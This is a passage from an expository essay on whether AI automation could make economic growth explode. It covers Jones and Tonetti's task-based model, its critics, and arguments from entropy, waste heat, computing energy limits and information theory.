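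Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also lie below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that puts it at 0.3 and two other studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, which should be no higher than the elasticity between capital and labour because firms can also replace labour by giving machines new tasks.

### Slow work takes a growing share

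In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when one kind of work becomes more productive and another does not. Suppose a set of plates and a haircut each take an hour of work, people always buy them in equal numbers, and productivity in the plate factory doubles every ten years. Over three decades, the time needed to produce one of each falls from 2 hours to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. Output per hour therefore rises by 33% in the first decade, 20% in the second and 11% in the third, even though the factory's productivity doubles in each. After thirty years, haircuts take up 89% of working time.

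Haircuts also become expensive relative to plates, because barbers' wages have to keep up with what barbers could earn elsewhere. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond compares the pay of a barista in Washington, about $17 an hour before tips, with the average Indian wage of $2 to $3. Machines can already pour coffee, but richer customers are willing to pay for a person, so preference as well as technical necessity can keep work in human hands.

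Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in 2019. In their model, the share of income that goes to owners of machines rises as machines take over more tasks, but when σ is below one, it falls as machines become more plentiful in the tasks they already do. The two effects can cancel out, so that growth stays steady and workers keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly all tasks. In research too, a few tasks that only humans do can prevent explosive growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, the 2019 model still allows growth to explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

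### What automation contributed after 1950

Jones and Tonetti study how much automation has mattered in practice, whereas the 2019 model shows what could happen. They divide production into a fixed list of essential tasks. Either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Productivity can rise because machines or people get better at their tasks, or for some other reason, such as better products.

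A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. The growth of TFP, the productivity measure introduced earlier, is then

growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share × gap

The baseline is the rate at which people improve at individual tasks plus the rate of the other improvements. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

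Official statistics measure TFP growth and capital's share of income, but not how many tasks machines have taken over. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 tasks per sector. Each task had to be essential, possible for people to do, and present in both 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did an average of 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

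The calculation for private business goes as follows.

1. The share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year.
2. Each task that machines take over lets people concentrate on the rest. With σ = 0.3, this raises the productivity of labour as a whole by at least 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year.
3. That productivity actually grew by 2.3% a year, so the baseline is at most −0.1%.
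4. TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, so the gap is at least (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or about 3.7 percentage points. With unrounded data it is 3.6.

Step 2 assumes that the tasks machines take over next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy to automate, while tasks they find easy, such as walking, are often hard to automate. A baseline near zero is more plausible than it may seem, because the official data already count better schooling separately. Without a computer, a graduate today would probably not invert a matrix much faster than a graduate in 1950.

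These figures may also explain why growth has been steady. If machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, productivity gets about the same boost each year. For growth to accelerate, that percentage has to rise. Jones and Tonetti find that it was roughly stable from 1950 and fell slightly after 2000.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Owners of capital would have received almost none of private business income in 2023, instead of 42%, because ever cheaper machines in a fixed set of tasks would have made up less and less of total cost. The faster improvement of machines would then have added almost nothing to growth, and at least 87% of private-business TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. If machines had instead stopped taking over tasks in 1987, the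 loss up to 2017 would have ranged from 20% of TFP growth in the computer industry to 57% in motor vehicles.

The calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as fast if firms could not use them for anything new. This is doubtful, because firms would have had less reason to improve them. The estimated loss also varies with σ, from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen.

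ChatGPT's estimates matter even more. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline for private business could be as high as 1.1% a year, nearly all of TFP growth, and the minimum gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in this case, but the minimum loss their method could establish would be at most about 4%. Automation might still have contributed much more than that, but the data would no longer show it. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to find its margin of error.

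The results also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more in January 2026, and at 3 or more across all sectors in March. A summary of their February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. The exact 87% figure therefore deserves little weight. The mechanism behind it is more secure, because with any elasticity well below one, a machine that improves at a fixed set of tasks matters less and less to total output.

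### Perfecting part of the economy

The same model gives a short formula for the effect of unlimited output in some tasks. Suppose that these tasks now account for a share s of total cost. In the formula for Y, each group of tasks contributes a part of the sum equal to its share of cost. Unlimited output reduces that part to zero and leaves 1 − s, so total output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

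| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (s = one third) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 |
| 95% of equally weighted tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. Unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 19% at σ = 0.3, though they give the figure as 18%. At σ = 0.5 the ratio of new output to old is 1/(1−s), where s is the improved tasks' share of cost. This is the same as Amdahl's ceiling, but with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

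According to Conversable Economist, the gain in Jones's published essay is also 19%, but for a cognitive share of half instead of a third. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, since 2^0.25 is about 1.19. A post on the blog Bayesian Investor gives 0.2 as the elasticity in a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper.

The formula holds the labour and machinery in the remaining tasks fixed, so it assumes that programmers and accountants whose work AI has taken over do nothing else. This assumption can matter more than whether σ is 0.2 or 0.3. If workers from the automated third of the economy moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with the same amount of machinery and σ = 0.3.

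The difference grows with the share of work that machines take over. If people do all the work at first and then concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, the exponent in the formula rises from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ). Perfecting 95% of tasks would then multiply output by about 72 instead of 3.6. The difference in exponents also explains much of the apparent conflict with Erdil and Besiroglu. Their eightfold rise in output when a quarter of tasks stay human matches the larger exponent at σ = 1/3, whereas the smaller exponent would give only a doubling.

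Full mobility is too optimistic an assumption, at least in the short run, because an accountant cannot rewire a building without training. But 19% is too low as a long-run estimate if people eventually change jobs. The formula also assumes a fixed set of tasks that machines can do, although better software could help engineers automate other work, such as driving or warehouse picking. The formula implies that output stays finite as long as σ is below one and some essential tasks depend on a limited supply of people, but the gains could still be large.

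### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add research to their model so that automation can spread. Machines help produce goods and ideas, and new ideas improve machines, which lets them take over more tasks. Ideas become harder to find at the rate that Bloom and his colleagues estimated, with f = −2. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at individual tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by judgement because the data indicate only that the rate is low.

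In the slower of the model's two simulations, machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business. In the faster one, all machines improve at the pace they have in the computer industry.

| | Slow simulation | Fast simulation |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
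| Growth of income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long-run outcome if human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | Growth approaches 19% a year | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the slow simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the fast simulation, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. As in the models of artificial workers, that date is only the point at which the equations stop working. Jones has since obtained somewhat faster results in his slides of May 2026, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where growth in the fast simulation reaches 13%, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

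The two simulations differ because of the feedback between ideas and automation. Jones and Tonetti summarise its strength in a number Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (growth of people's productivity in individual tasks + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

For the slow simulation, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and for the fast one it is (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2. The exact values are 0.95 and 2.06. If Φ is above 1, each round of ideas and automation leads to a larger one and growth explodes, much as in the acceleration condition for an economy of artificial workers. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. When n is 1%, growth settles at 19% a year for Φ = 0.95 but only 9% for Φ = 0.90.

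A small error in Φ therefore greatly changes where the slow simulation ends up but barely changes its path over the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, these paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and data from 1950 to 2023 cannot show which one the economy is on.

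Weak links also delay the explosion in the fast simulation. A simpler equation with the same starting growth and the same Φ reaches infinity after about 23 years, while the full model takes about 40. The fast simulation starts at about twice the historical growth rate, so it describes an economy that is already growing faster than 2%. The history of other machines gives no reason to expect that tractors or construction equipment will suddenly improve as fast as computers have, so the case for the fast simulation has to rest on what AI can do.

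Economists also disagree about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise annual TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would raise productivity by less than 1% on the first estimate and about 7% on the second. The larger figure would be a big gain by historical standards, since TFP in American private business grew by only 1.2% a year after 1950, but growth would still be far from explosive.

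### Whether the last human tasks will stay slow

In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that predates Jones and Tonetti's paper, Hammond criticises the models that predict explosive growth. He argues that fitting growth models to historical data is often little more than curve fitting, and that economists still cannot agree on which model explains why some countries are richer than others. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only until the economy reaches a higher level.

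Hammond's objection to the method applies equally to models that predict slow growth. Jones and Tonetti choose the curve that describes how hard each task is to automate so that it fits capital's share of income in four years between 1950 and 2023. They then use the same curve for the last fifth of tasks, which nobody has yet automated. Their simulations usefully show how the result depends on each assumption, but as forecasts beyond a few decades they are little more reliable than the models Hammond criticises.

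Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper's account of the past but questions five of the assumptions behind its forecasts.

- Every new idea improves all machines in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back.
- Ideas about AI are not separate from other ideas, so the model cannot show AI systems speeding up AI research in particular.
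- The difficulty of finding ideas stays the same, although AI may help scientists to combine earlier work and choose better experiments.
- AI workers are not a separate input with their own rate of growth.
- Either a person or a machine does each task, whereas people often work with AI, which could make them faster at the very tasks that hold back output.

The first and last objections challenge a central part of the model, because slow growth depends on bottleneck tasks improving slowly. They are not decisive, since companies also had good reasons to work on bottlenecks in the past, and the historical pace of automation already reflects those efforts. The fourth objection is weaker than it looks because the model already counts an AI system that does a person's job as a machine, so a separate input would matter only if AI workers multiplied faster than other machines. Coey does not build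 an alternative model, and says that suggesting extensions is much easier than working them out.

An elasticity estimated from past machines may not apply to machines that can do nearly every task. A loom could replace a weaver but not a manager or a driver, so the studies of capital and labour measured what firms did when machines could replace only some of their workers. If AI systems and robots can do nearly all jobs, firms will find it much easier to replace labour with capital, and the old estimates will be too low.

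The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, need not change when machines become able to do them. A house needs both wiring and a roof, whoever does the work, so σ could stay at 0.3 even if machines could do both. Growth can therefore become explosive without any change in σ if machines take over all the essential tasks. Most of the disagreement is about whether and when that will happen.

Firms can also change their production methods so that a task is no longer needed. A lift that runs without an operator, for example, does not need a machine to make conversation with passengers. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist, so their method leaves out bottlenecks that firms removed by redesigning the work. They treat new methods as better ways of doing old tasks, which keeps the model simple but may make the remaining tasks look more permanent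 than they are.

Physical work is the most obvious candidate for a lasting weak link. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers eventually take over all essential work and labour's share of income falls to zero. Bara assumes instead that people will always have to do some physical tasks. Workers then keep a constant share of income however much computing power there is.

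But this bottleneck does not stop growth, because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at one. If the two have equal weight and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 10% a year, even if the number and productivity of workers never rise. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same bottleneck would cap output. Bara also assumes that humans will always do the physical work. If automating a physical task takes a finite amount of computing power, however large, enough growth in computing would eventually automate it too.

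Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that they expect people to keep for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger who writes Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that economic growth requires. The blogger forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in the faster simulation, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when general-purpose robots arrive. The blogger's evidence is mainly the rapid progress of AI on cognitive tasks, especially the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Extending that trend to nursing and electrical work is a guess, but the paper's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could not show a more recent break from past trends.

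The same post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is true of the human bottleneck, but with an elasticity below one, any other essential input that is hard to expand would be just as important. The author expects such inputs, including energy, to limit growth after 2030.

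## Arguments from entropy and physical limits

A fully automated economy would still have to obey the laws of physics. Some writers have used the law of increasing entropy to argue that technological change will soon slow down or that economic growth has to end. A related argument is that copying and computing cannot keep producing new knowledge. These arguments need separate answers because "entropy" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

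In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer sees. While cream lies on top of black coffee, its particles can only be in the upper part of the cup. After stirring, they can be anywhere in the cup, which allows many more arrangements and means entropy is higher. According to the second law of thermodynamics, entropy does not fall in a system cut off from its surroundings.

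In information theory, entropy is the average information in a message, measured in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the result carries 0.47 bits on average, because the receiver could usually have guessed it. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) explains that the measures used in physics and in information theory are closely related. None of them measures how organised or interesting something is, since all are highest for things that are completely random.

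### Milestones on a bell curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a forecaster, has argued for more than twenty years that the pace of change is close to its historical peak. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, took thirteen lists of turning points and combined them into 28 milestones. They run from the Big Bang to a cluster made up of the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. He then turns the dates into a measure of complexity:

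1. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone.
2. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important.
3. The complexity that each one adds is then proportional to 1 divided by the number of years until the next.

Nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA form a cluster that Modis dates to 1950. The internet followed 45 years later, so the cluster's complexity is 1/45, or about 0.022.

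Modis fits two curves to these values, with the number of the milestone instead of its date on the horizontal axis. One is an exponential, which rises by the same percentage at each milestone. The other is a bell curve, which shows how much is added at each step when the total follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

total complexity = M / (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

Here x is the milestone number, M is the ceiling, α is the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. The total rises almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at the midpoint and then levels off. In the best fit, the midpoint falls at milestone 28, so each later milestone should add less complexity than the one before, and the gaps between milestones should grow.

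Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, turns the curves into dates by taking the reciprocal of each milestone's complexity as the number of years until the next. The bell curve puts milestone 29 in 2033 with a complexity of 0.0223, so milestone 30 should follow about 45 years later, in 2078. Milestone 30 has a complexity of 0.0146, which puts milestone 31 about 68 years after that, in 2146. The exponential curve puts milestones 29 to 33 in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Modis saw no event important enough to be a milestone in those years, and counts this as evidence for the bell curve.

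In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) limits his earlier list to milestones in human history, starting with the domestication of fire, and adds AI as a new milestone in 2023. If AI is the 29th milestone of the old list, it came ten years before the date forecast by the bell curve and 14 years after the date forecast by the exponential. The new fit puts the next milestone around 2050.

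The table uses the dates that Modis (2026) gives in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* for the six most recent of his 14 milestones.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Complexity (1/years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.003 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.010 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 | 0.022 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.022 |
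| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.036 |
| AI | 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |

No interval in the table is longer than the one before it, so by Modis's own measure the pace has not yet fallen. The predicted decline comes from using a logistic curve, whose growth rises until the midpoint and then falls. A pace that settled at one milestone every 30 years would fit these dates equally well. Modis is more cautious in his 2026 paper, where he calls the milestones a heuristic indicator and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

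The original forecast for the next five centuries also depended too heavily on one data point, the dating of the internet to 1995. Modis concedes that the two curves describe the 28 milestones about equally well except at the end. The last five intervals between milestones are 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. Each of the first three is about two and a half to three times as long as the next, but the last two are nearly equal. If Modis had dated the internet to 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET connected its first computers, the last interval would have been 19 years and the old trend would have continued. That date would also have left a 54-year gap before AI, so it would only have postponed the slowdown.

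### Choosing what counts as a milestone

The 2025 list condenses 128 events from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, with a few additions from other scientists. Treating the resulting milestones as equally important is a strong assumption, since it gives the wheel and writing the same weight as the internet. It also means that "complexity" measures only how often milestones occur.

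Recent events also seem more important than distant ones, so a list drawn up from memory will be crowded near the present. Modis raised this problem himself, and replies that the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine his fit and that people are unlikely to have forgotten any of the most important events in so short a period. Even if he is right, he is fitting a curve with three parameters to about six informative points.

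The same dates can also support the opposite forecast. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, fits the older list with a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

The formula accounts for 99.9% of the variation and becomes infinite in 2029. A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used none of the same sources, gives 2027.

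The same formula would result if people remembered milestones so that each one on a list was twice as old as the next. A milestone from 1,600 years ago would be followed by another 800 years later, and that one by another 400 years later. The rate of milestones would then always be 2 divided by the age, which is almost exactly Korotayev's formula, and it would become infinite at the moment from which the ages are counted. Kevin Kelly makes this objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn such a chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended one of Kurzweil's charts to the present and found the same thing. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kurzweil answers that it is not valid to extend a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes.

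Korotayev accepts in another chapter that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic curve, but concludes that most of the acceleration was real. World population provides some independent support, because it followed a very similar curve until the early 1970s, and population counts do not depend on which inventions historians remember. However, his formula implies about five milestones between 1995 and 2026, and Modis's list has only one. Korotayev also expects the pace to slow after the date at which his formula breaks down. The lists therefore give some reason to doubt that milestones will keep arriving at ever shorter intervals, but little reason to expect the long decline that Modis forecasts.

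### Why a coffee cup is a poor model of the Earth

Modis also offers a physical reason for the bell curve. He defines complexity as the rate at which entropy changes, C = dS/dt. If entropy follows an S-shaped curve towards a maximum, complexity has to rise and then fall.

Modis's main example is cream mixing into coffee, which Aaronson and his colleagues simulated. They filled the top half of a grid with cream and the bottom half with coffee, then repeatedly swapped neighbouring particles at random. To measure complexity, they blurred the image and measured its compressed file size. Separate layers and a uniform mixture both compress well, while the swirls in between do not. Complexity rose and then fell, as Modis says it should.

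But their measure of complexity is not the rate of change of entropy, which is how Modis defines it. When two liquids diffuse into each other, the mixed layer widens with the square root of time. Entropy therefore grows fastest at the beginning, when the pattern is still simple, so Modis's definition wrongly puts the peak of complexity there in his own example. It would also give a printed book almost no complexity, because the book's entropy hardly changes. Modis concedes in the 2025 paper that the definition does not hold in general and is useful only qualitatively. Aaronson and colleagues also show that complexity never becomes large if the particles do not interact, and they know of no general principle that makes it rise and fall in closed systems.

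The simulated cup exchanges nothing with its surroundings, but the Earth absorbs light from the Sun's surface, which is about 5,500 °C, and radiates the same energy into space as infrared at an average of about −18 °C. Cold radiation carries more entropy per unit of energy than hot radiation, so the planet continually gets rid of entropy. This lets plants, animals and factories maintain their order without breaking the second law. Modis himself calls the world of his milestones an open system. The Sun should supply energy for about another five billion years, so there is no physical reason to expect a peak in this century, a date that comes entirely from the milestones.

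Modis has a better argument that does not depend on entropy. By his figures, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity curve did. That is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and contribute something new. He admits this does not prove a causal link. But if people drive invention, the growth models give a reason to expect a slowdown, though they also imply that artificial researchers could prevent it.

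Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process of exponential growth eventually turns out to be an S-curve. In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies but says that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Modis thinks a larger S-curve encloses the whole series. Both descriptions fit the past, and choosing between them would require knowing how high any overall limit is.

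### How much room the Earth leaves

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that thermodynamics limits economic growth. In his account, an economy turns low-entropy resources, such as coal and concentrated ores, into heat and scattered waste. A piece of coal can be burned only once. In *Energy And Economic Myths*, Georgescu-Roegen (1975) criticised the hope that human ingenuity will defeat the entropy law. He concluded that a finite environment cannot support a growing economy forever, or even one of constant size.

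The usual objection is that the Earth is not a closed system. Bio Based Press' *Economists, listen* (2016) calls the belief that it is closed the misconception behind many pessimistic forecasts. Some of the confusion arises because physicists often use "closed" for a system that exchanges energy but not matter. McMahon explains in *Economics entropy and sustainability* that the Earth is nearly closed in that sense, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat but gains very little material. Georgescu-Roegen knew that the Sun supplies energy, but he also claimed that materials wear down and scatter beyond recovery. He proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics, though physicists do not recognise it as one.

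Entropy sets a minimum on the energy needed for recycling, a constraint that the physicist Dallas Kennedy discusses in *The Thermodynamics and Economics of Waste* (1993). Extracting a mole of a substance from a very dilute mixture takes at least R · T · ln(1/x) of work, where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and x the share of the substance in the mixture. For copper at one atom in a million, this comes to about 0.54 megajoules per kilogram, the energy in a tablespoon of petrol. Actual recovery takes far more energy, because machines have to handle all the material around the copper. Scattered materials can still be recovered, given enough energy and equipment.

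Lozada (2016) applies the argument to the solar system instead of the Earth. The solar system can still produce only a fixed amount of entropy before it reaches its final uniform state, and he treats this amount as a resource that economic activity can use up, as mining uses up an ore. The reasoning is sound, but humanity's energy use is only about one twenty-trillionth of the Sun's output, so it barely affects how long the resource will last.

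Waste heat sets a much nearer limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever they use it for. A rough calculation shows how long energy use could grow before that heat became a serious problem.

1. World energy use in 2023 was about 620 exajoules, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. This is an average of 19.6 terawatts.
2. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, a standard figure in NASA's accounts of the planet's energy budget. Over the whole surface this makes about 122,000 terawatts.
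3. One percent of that is 1,220 terawatts, or 62 times present energy use.
4. At a growth rate g, energy use reaches that level in ln 62 / ln(1 + g) years.

One percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, about 60% of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The physicist Tom Murphy uses the slower growth rate in the table, 2.3% a year, in similar calculations because it multiplies energy use by roughly ten in a century.

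| Limit | Room for growth | Years at 2.3% a year | Years at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 62 times | 182 | 16 |
| The same, but each unit of energy yields ten times as much output | 620 times | 283 | 25 |
| Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight | 6,200 times | 384 | 33 |

An economy that grew explosively without using energy more efficiently would reach the first limit in less than two decades. A tenfold gain in efficiency would add about a century at the slower rate but only nine years at the faster one. Solar power would also leave more room for growth, because panels mostly use sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway and so add less heat than reactors do. Industry in space would not heat the Earth at all.

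None of this prevents growth from starting fast. Suppose that growth slows as output Y approaches a ceiling M, as it does on a logistic curve:

growth rate = g · (1 − Y/M)

If the ceiling is 62 times present output and g is 30%, growth starts at 29.5% a year and is still 15% when output reaches 31 times its present level, half the ceiling. Such a physical limit determines how large the economy can become and how long rapid growth can last, but it has almost no effect on the initial growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim that output could grow about a hundredfold before running short of land or energy is therefore enough for their purpose, since a hundredfold rise at 30% a year takes less than 18 years.

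### The minimum energy of computing

Copying a program uses very little energy, but running it uses a good deal. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases a bit. Before the erasure the memory cell can be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. The cell's entropy falls by k · ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At temperature T this takes

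E = k · T · ln 2

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and draws 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That energy could erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If each operation had to erase a thousand bits, which is a guess, the chip would use about 250,000 times the minimum.

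Engineers may not be able to use all that room. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that the present type of chip can become only about 200 times more efficient, because wires and leaking current also waste energy. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, a 200-fold gain would take 19 years and a 250,000-fold gain about 45. In principle, a reversible computer, which rarely erases information, could use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one. Kurzweil, in his reply to Modis, estimates that computing could still improve by a factor of trillions, which would require something very different from present chips. Today's shortages of chips and power have more to do with factories and electricity grids than with these limits.

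### How long growth of any kind can last

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky uses physical limits to argue that the world economy cannot grow by 2% a year indefinitely. After another 8,200 years at that rate, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

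Economic value can grow moderately without a proportional increase in matter, since a better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. But it is hard to believe that value could grow to several times today's world economy per atom.

Karnofsky concludes that the steady growth of the past two centuries is an unusual phase that people should not treat as the natural state of the world. It could give way to stagnation, collapse or an explosion. His argument weakens the view that 2% growth is the safe default and that any other forecast bears the burden of proof. It does not show when the phase will end, because 2% growth could continue for a long time within 8,200 years. At 30% a year, the economy would take about 620 years to reach the size it would reach in 8,200 years at 2%.

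### Copying without decay

The second law of thermodynamics does not imply that all copies must degrade, as photocopies of photocopies do, or that a civilisation that relies on copying will gradually lose what it knows. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed why in 1948.

Suppose that a copying machine gets each bit wrong 1% of the time. After 100 generations of copies, about 43% of the bits are wrong, which is close to random noise. Now let the machine write every bit three times and have each reader take the majority. The reader is misled only if at least two of the three are wrong, which happens with probability

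3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five repetitions, the error rate falls to about 0.00001. If errors are corrected in every generation before the next copy is made, about one bit in a thousand of a text is wrong after 100 generations.

Repetition is a wasteful way to do this. Shannon proved that cleverer codes can make the error rate as small as one likes while adding only a limited number of extra bits. At an error rate of 1%, about 9 extra bits for every 100 are enough in principle, if the code works on long blocks of data.

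Digital copying removes the gradual loss of accuracy that came with copying by hand. The second law still holds, because correcting errors means erasing the record of what went wrong, and erasure gives off heat. Landauer's minimum for this heat is tiny, about two billionths of a joule for a terabyte with 1% of its bits wrong. People can still lose data if they stop maintaining it or lose the machines that read it, but preventing this is a matter of cost and care rather than a physical limit.

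### What processing can add

Accurate copies preserve knowledge without adding to it. A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to extend this to computing. Let X be a fact about the world, Y some data about it, and Z anything that a computer works out from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that can be learned about X from Y. It equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of X and Y together.

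If a witness reports the result of a fair coin toss correctly nine times in ten, the report contains 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Analyzing the report or making a thousand copies of it cannot raise that number, but a second, independent witness who is equally reliable raises it to 0.74. Similarly, a million copies of an AI scientist that all read the same measurements cannot extract more information about nature than those measurements contain, so at some point they need new measurements.

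The weakness of this argument is that Shannon's theory ignores the work needed to extract information. The product of two very large primes fully determines them, so in Shannon's sense it contains them, but finding them may take longer than anyone can wait. Aaronson and his colleagues describe a measure that captures part of this difference, the computer scientist Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to run. An object therefore has great depth if its description is short but computing the object from it takes a long time.

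The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but people studied the game for centuries without finding most of those moves. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero started from the rules, played against itself and overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of training. It received no new information about chess in Shannon's sense. Xu, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information by what an observer with limited computing power can predict, and show that processing can increase information of this kind.

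The inequality therefore limits what thought alone can discover, but does not show how close science is to that limit. In mathematics the axioms already determine what follows from them, so more computation can keep producing new results. Drug developers often need to know how a particular molecule behaves in a human body, and if existing data do not settle that, somebody has to test it. This fits the forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse that AI will speed up mathematics more than fields with slow experiments.

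AI systems trained on text that other AI systems wrote can get worse when no new information comes in. Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. The text got worse, and unusual content tended to disappear first. This happens because each sample leaves out some of the rare cases. For example, if each generation estimates the spread of a bell curve from 100 samples of the previous generation's curve, the variance shrinks by 1% on average each time, and only 37% of it is left after 100 generations. Error correction does not help, because each model already copies its predecessor's sample accurately.

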